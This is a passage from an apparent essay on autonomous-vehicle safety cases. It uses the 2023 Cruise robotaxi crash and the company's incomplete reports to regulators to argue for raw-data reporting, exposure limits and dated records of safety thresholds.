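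### Cruise and the missing part of the report

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked but hit her before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled toward the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise staff met regulators the next day. They knew about the dragging but didn't mention it, and relied on a video that connection problems disrupted. The company's first written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change how they behaved after a collision.

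A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence it reviewed did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Cruise later agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million. In November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month.

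Cruise's safety case for that software is also unpublished, so we can again only infer its contents. Pulling over after a collision is usually sensible, because other traffic may hit a car that stops in its lane. The case must have relied, at least implicitly, on the assumption that the car could detect when moving was safe. The crash showed that this assumption was false. Maintaining the case would have required Cruise to disable the manoeuvre or stop the fleet that night, until engineers knew when the software could repeat the mistake. Instead, the cars kept carrying passengers in San Francisco for three weeks, until the state intervened.

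It would also have required a complete report. Regulators who knew only about the first impact could reasonably have blamed another driver for the accident, but the dragging concerned Cruise's own design. Under the British Act, if a company withheld such a fact, it and its managers could be prosecuted.

A safety case can't force people to report honestly, but it can make omissions harder if the company automatically sends its raw recording to the regulator after any collision with a person, before the lawyers and public relations staff have discussed the collision. That way, the people with the most to lose don't decide what the regulator learns.

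### Deploying first and justifying later

A critic could say that updating a safety case during operation weakens the requirement to justify the system in advance. If a company may correct its case every month, it can launch the service with a weak argument, collect data from the public and add the evidence later. People on the campus would then be test subjects without their consent.

Monitoring should test claims the company has already justified, not replace that justification. Before the shuttles carry anyone, the company needs evidence for every claim, a threshold for each important indicator and a plan for what happens when the service exceeds it. If the company later weakens a claim, it must also restrict the service. For example, if a detector turns out to miss wheelchair users, the company can't keep running shuttles that rely on it past the dialysis unit while the supplier collects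 better pictures.

The company can also limit how many people are exposed while it learns. If the true rate of serious injury were ten times the claimed limit, the full fleet would seriously injure about one person in its first year. Two shuttles running for three months would cover 20,000 km, with an expected 0.04 serious injuries. They would still encounter about 400 pedestrians stepping out, enough to reveal a detector that misses one in 100 but not one that misses one in 1,000.

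This reply has limits. Some dangers are so rare or strange that nobody will discover them before a large fleet is running, as Cruise's engineers found, so the public does bear some of the risk of discovering them. The rule about reducing the service also becomes harder to follow as the service grows. A company can easily withdraw two shuttles, but if a city's residents depend on 3,000 robotaxis, the city and investors will press the company to keep them running.

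A company can also abuse updates. If it counts 10 misses against a threshold of 5 and then raises the threshold to 12, the indicator will not show a problem. An outsider can detect this only with access to dated versions of the case, including the old thresholds and the reasons for changing them. Under No. 185, an approval authority could demand this history. In the United States, no federal rule currently gives anyone outside the company a right to see it before something goes wrong.
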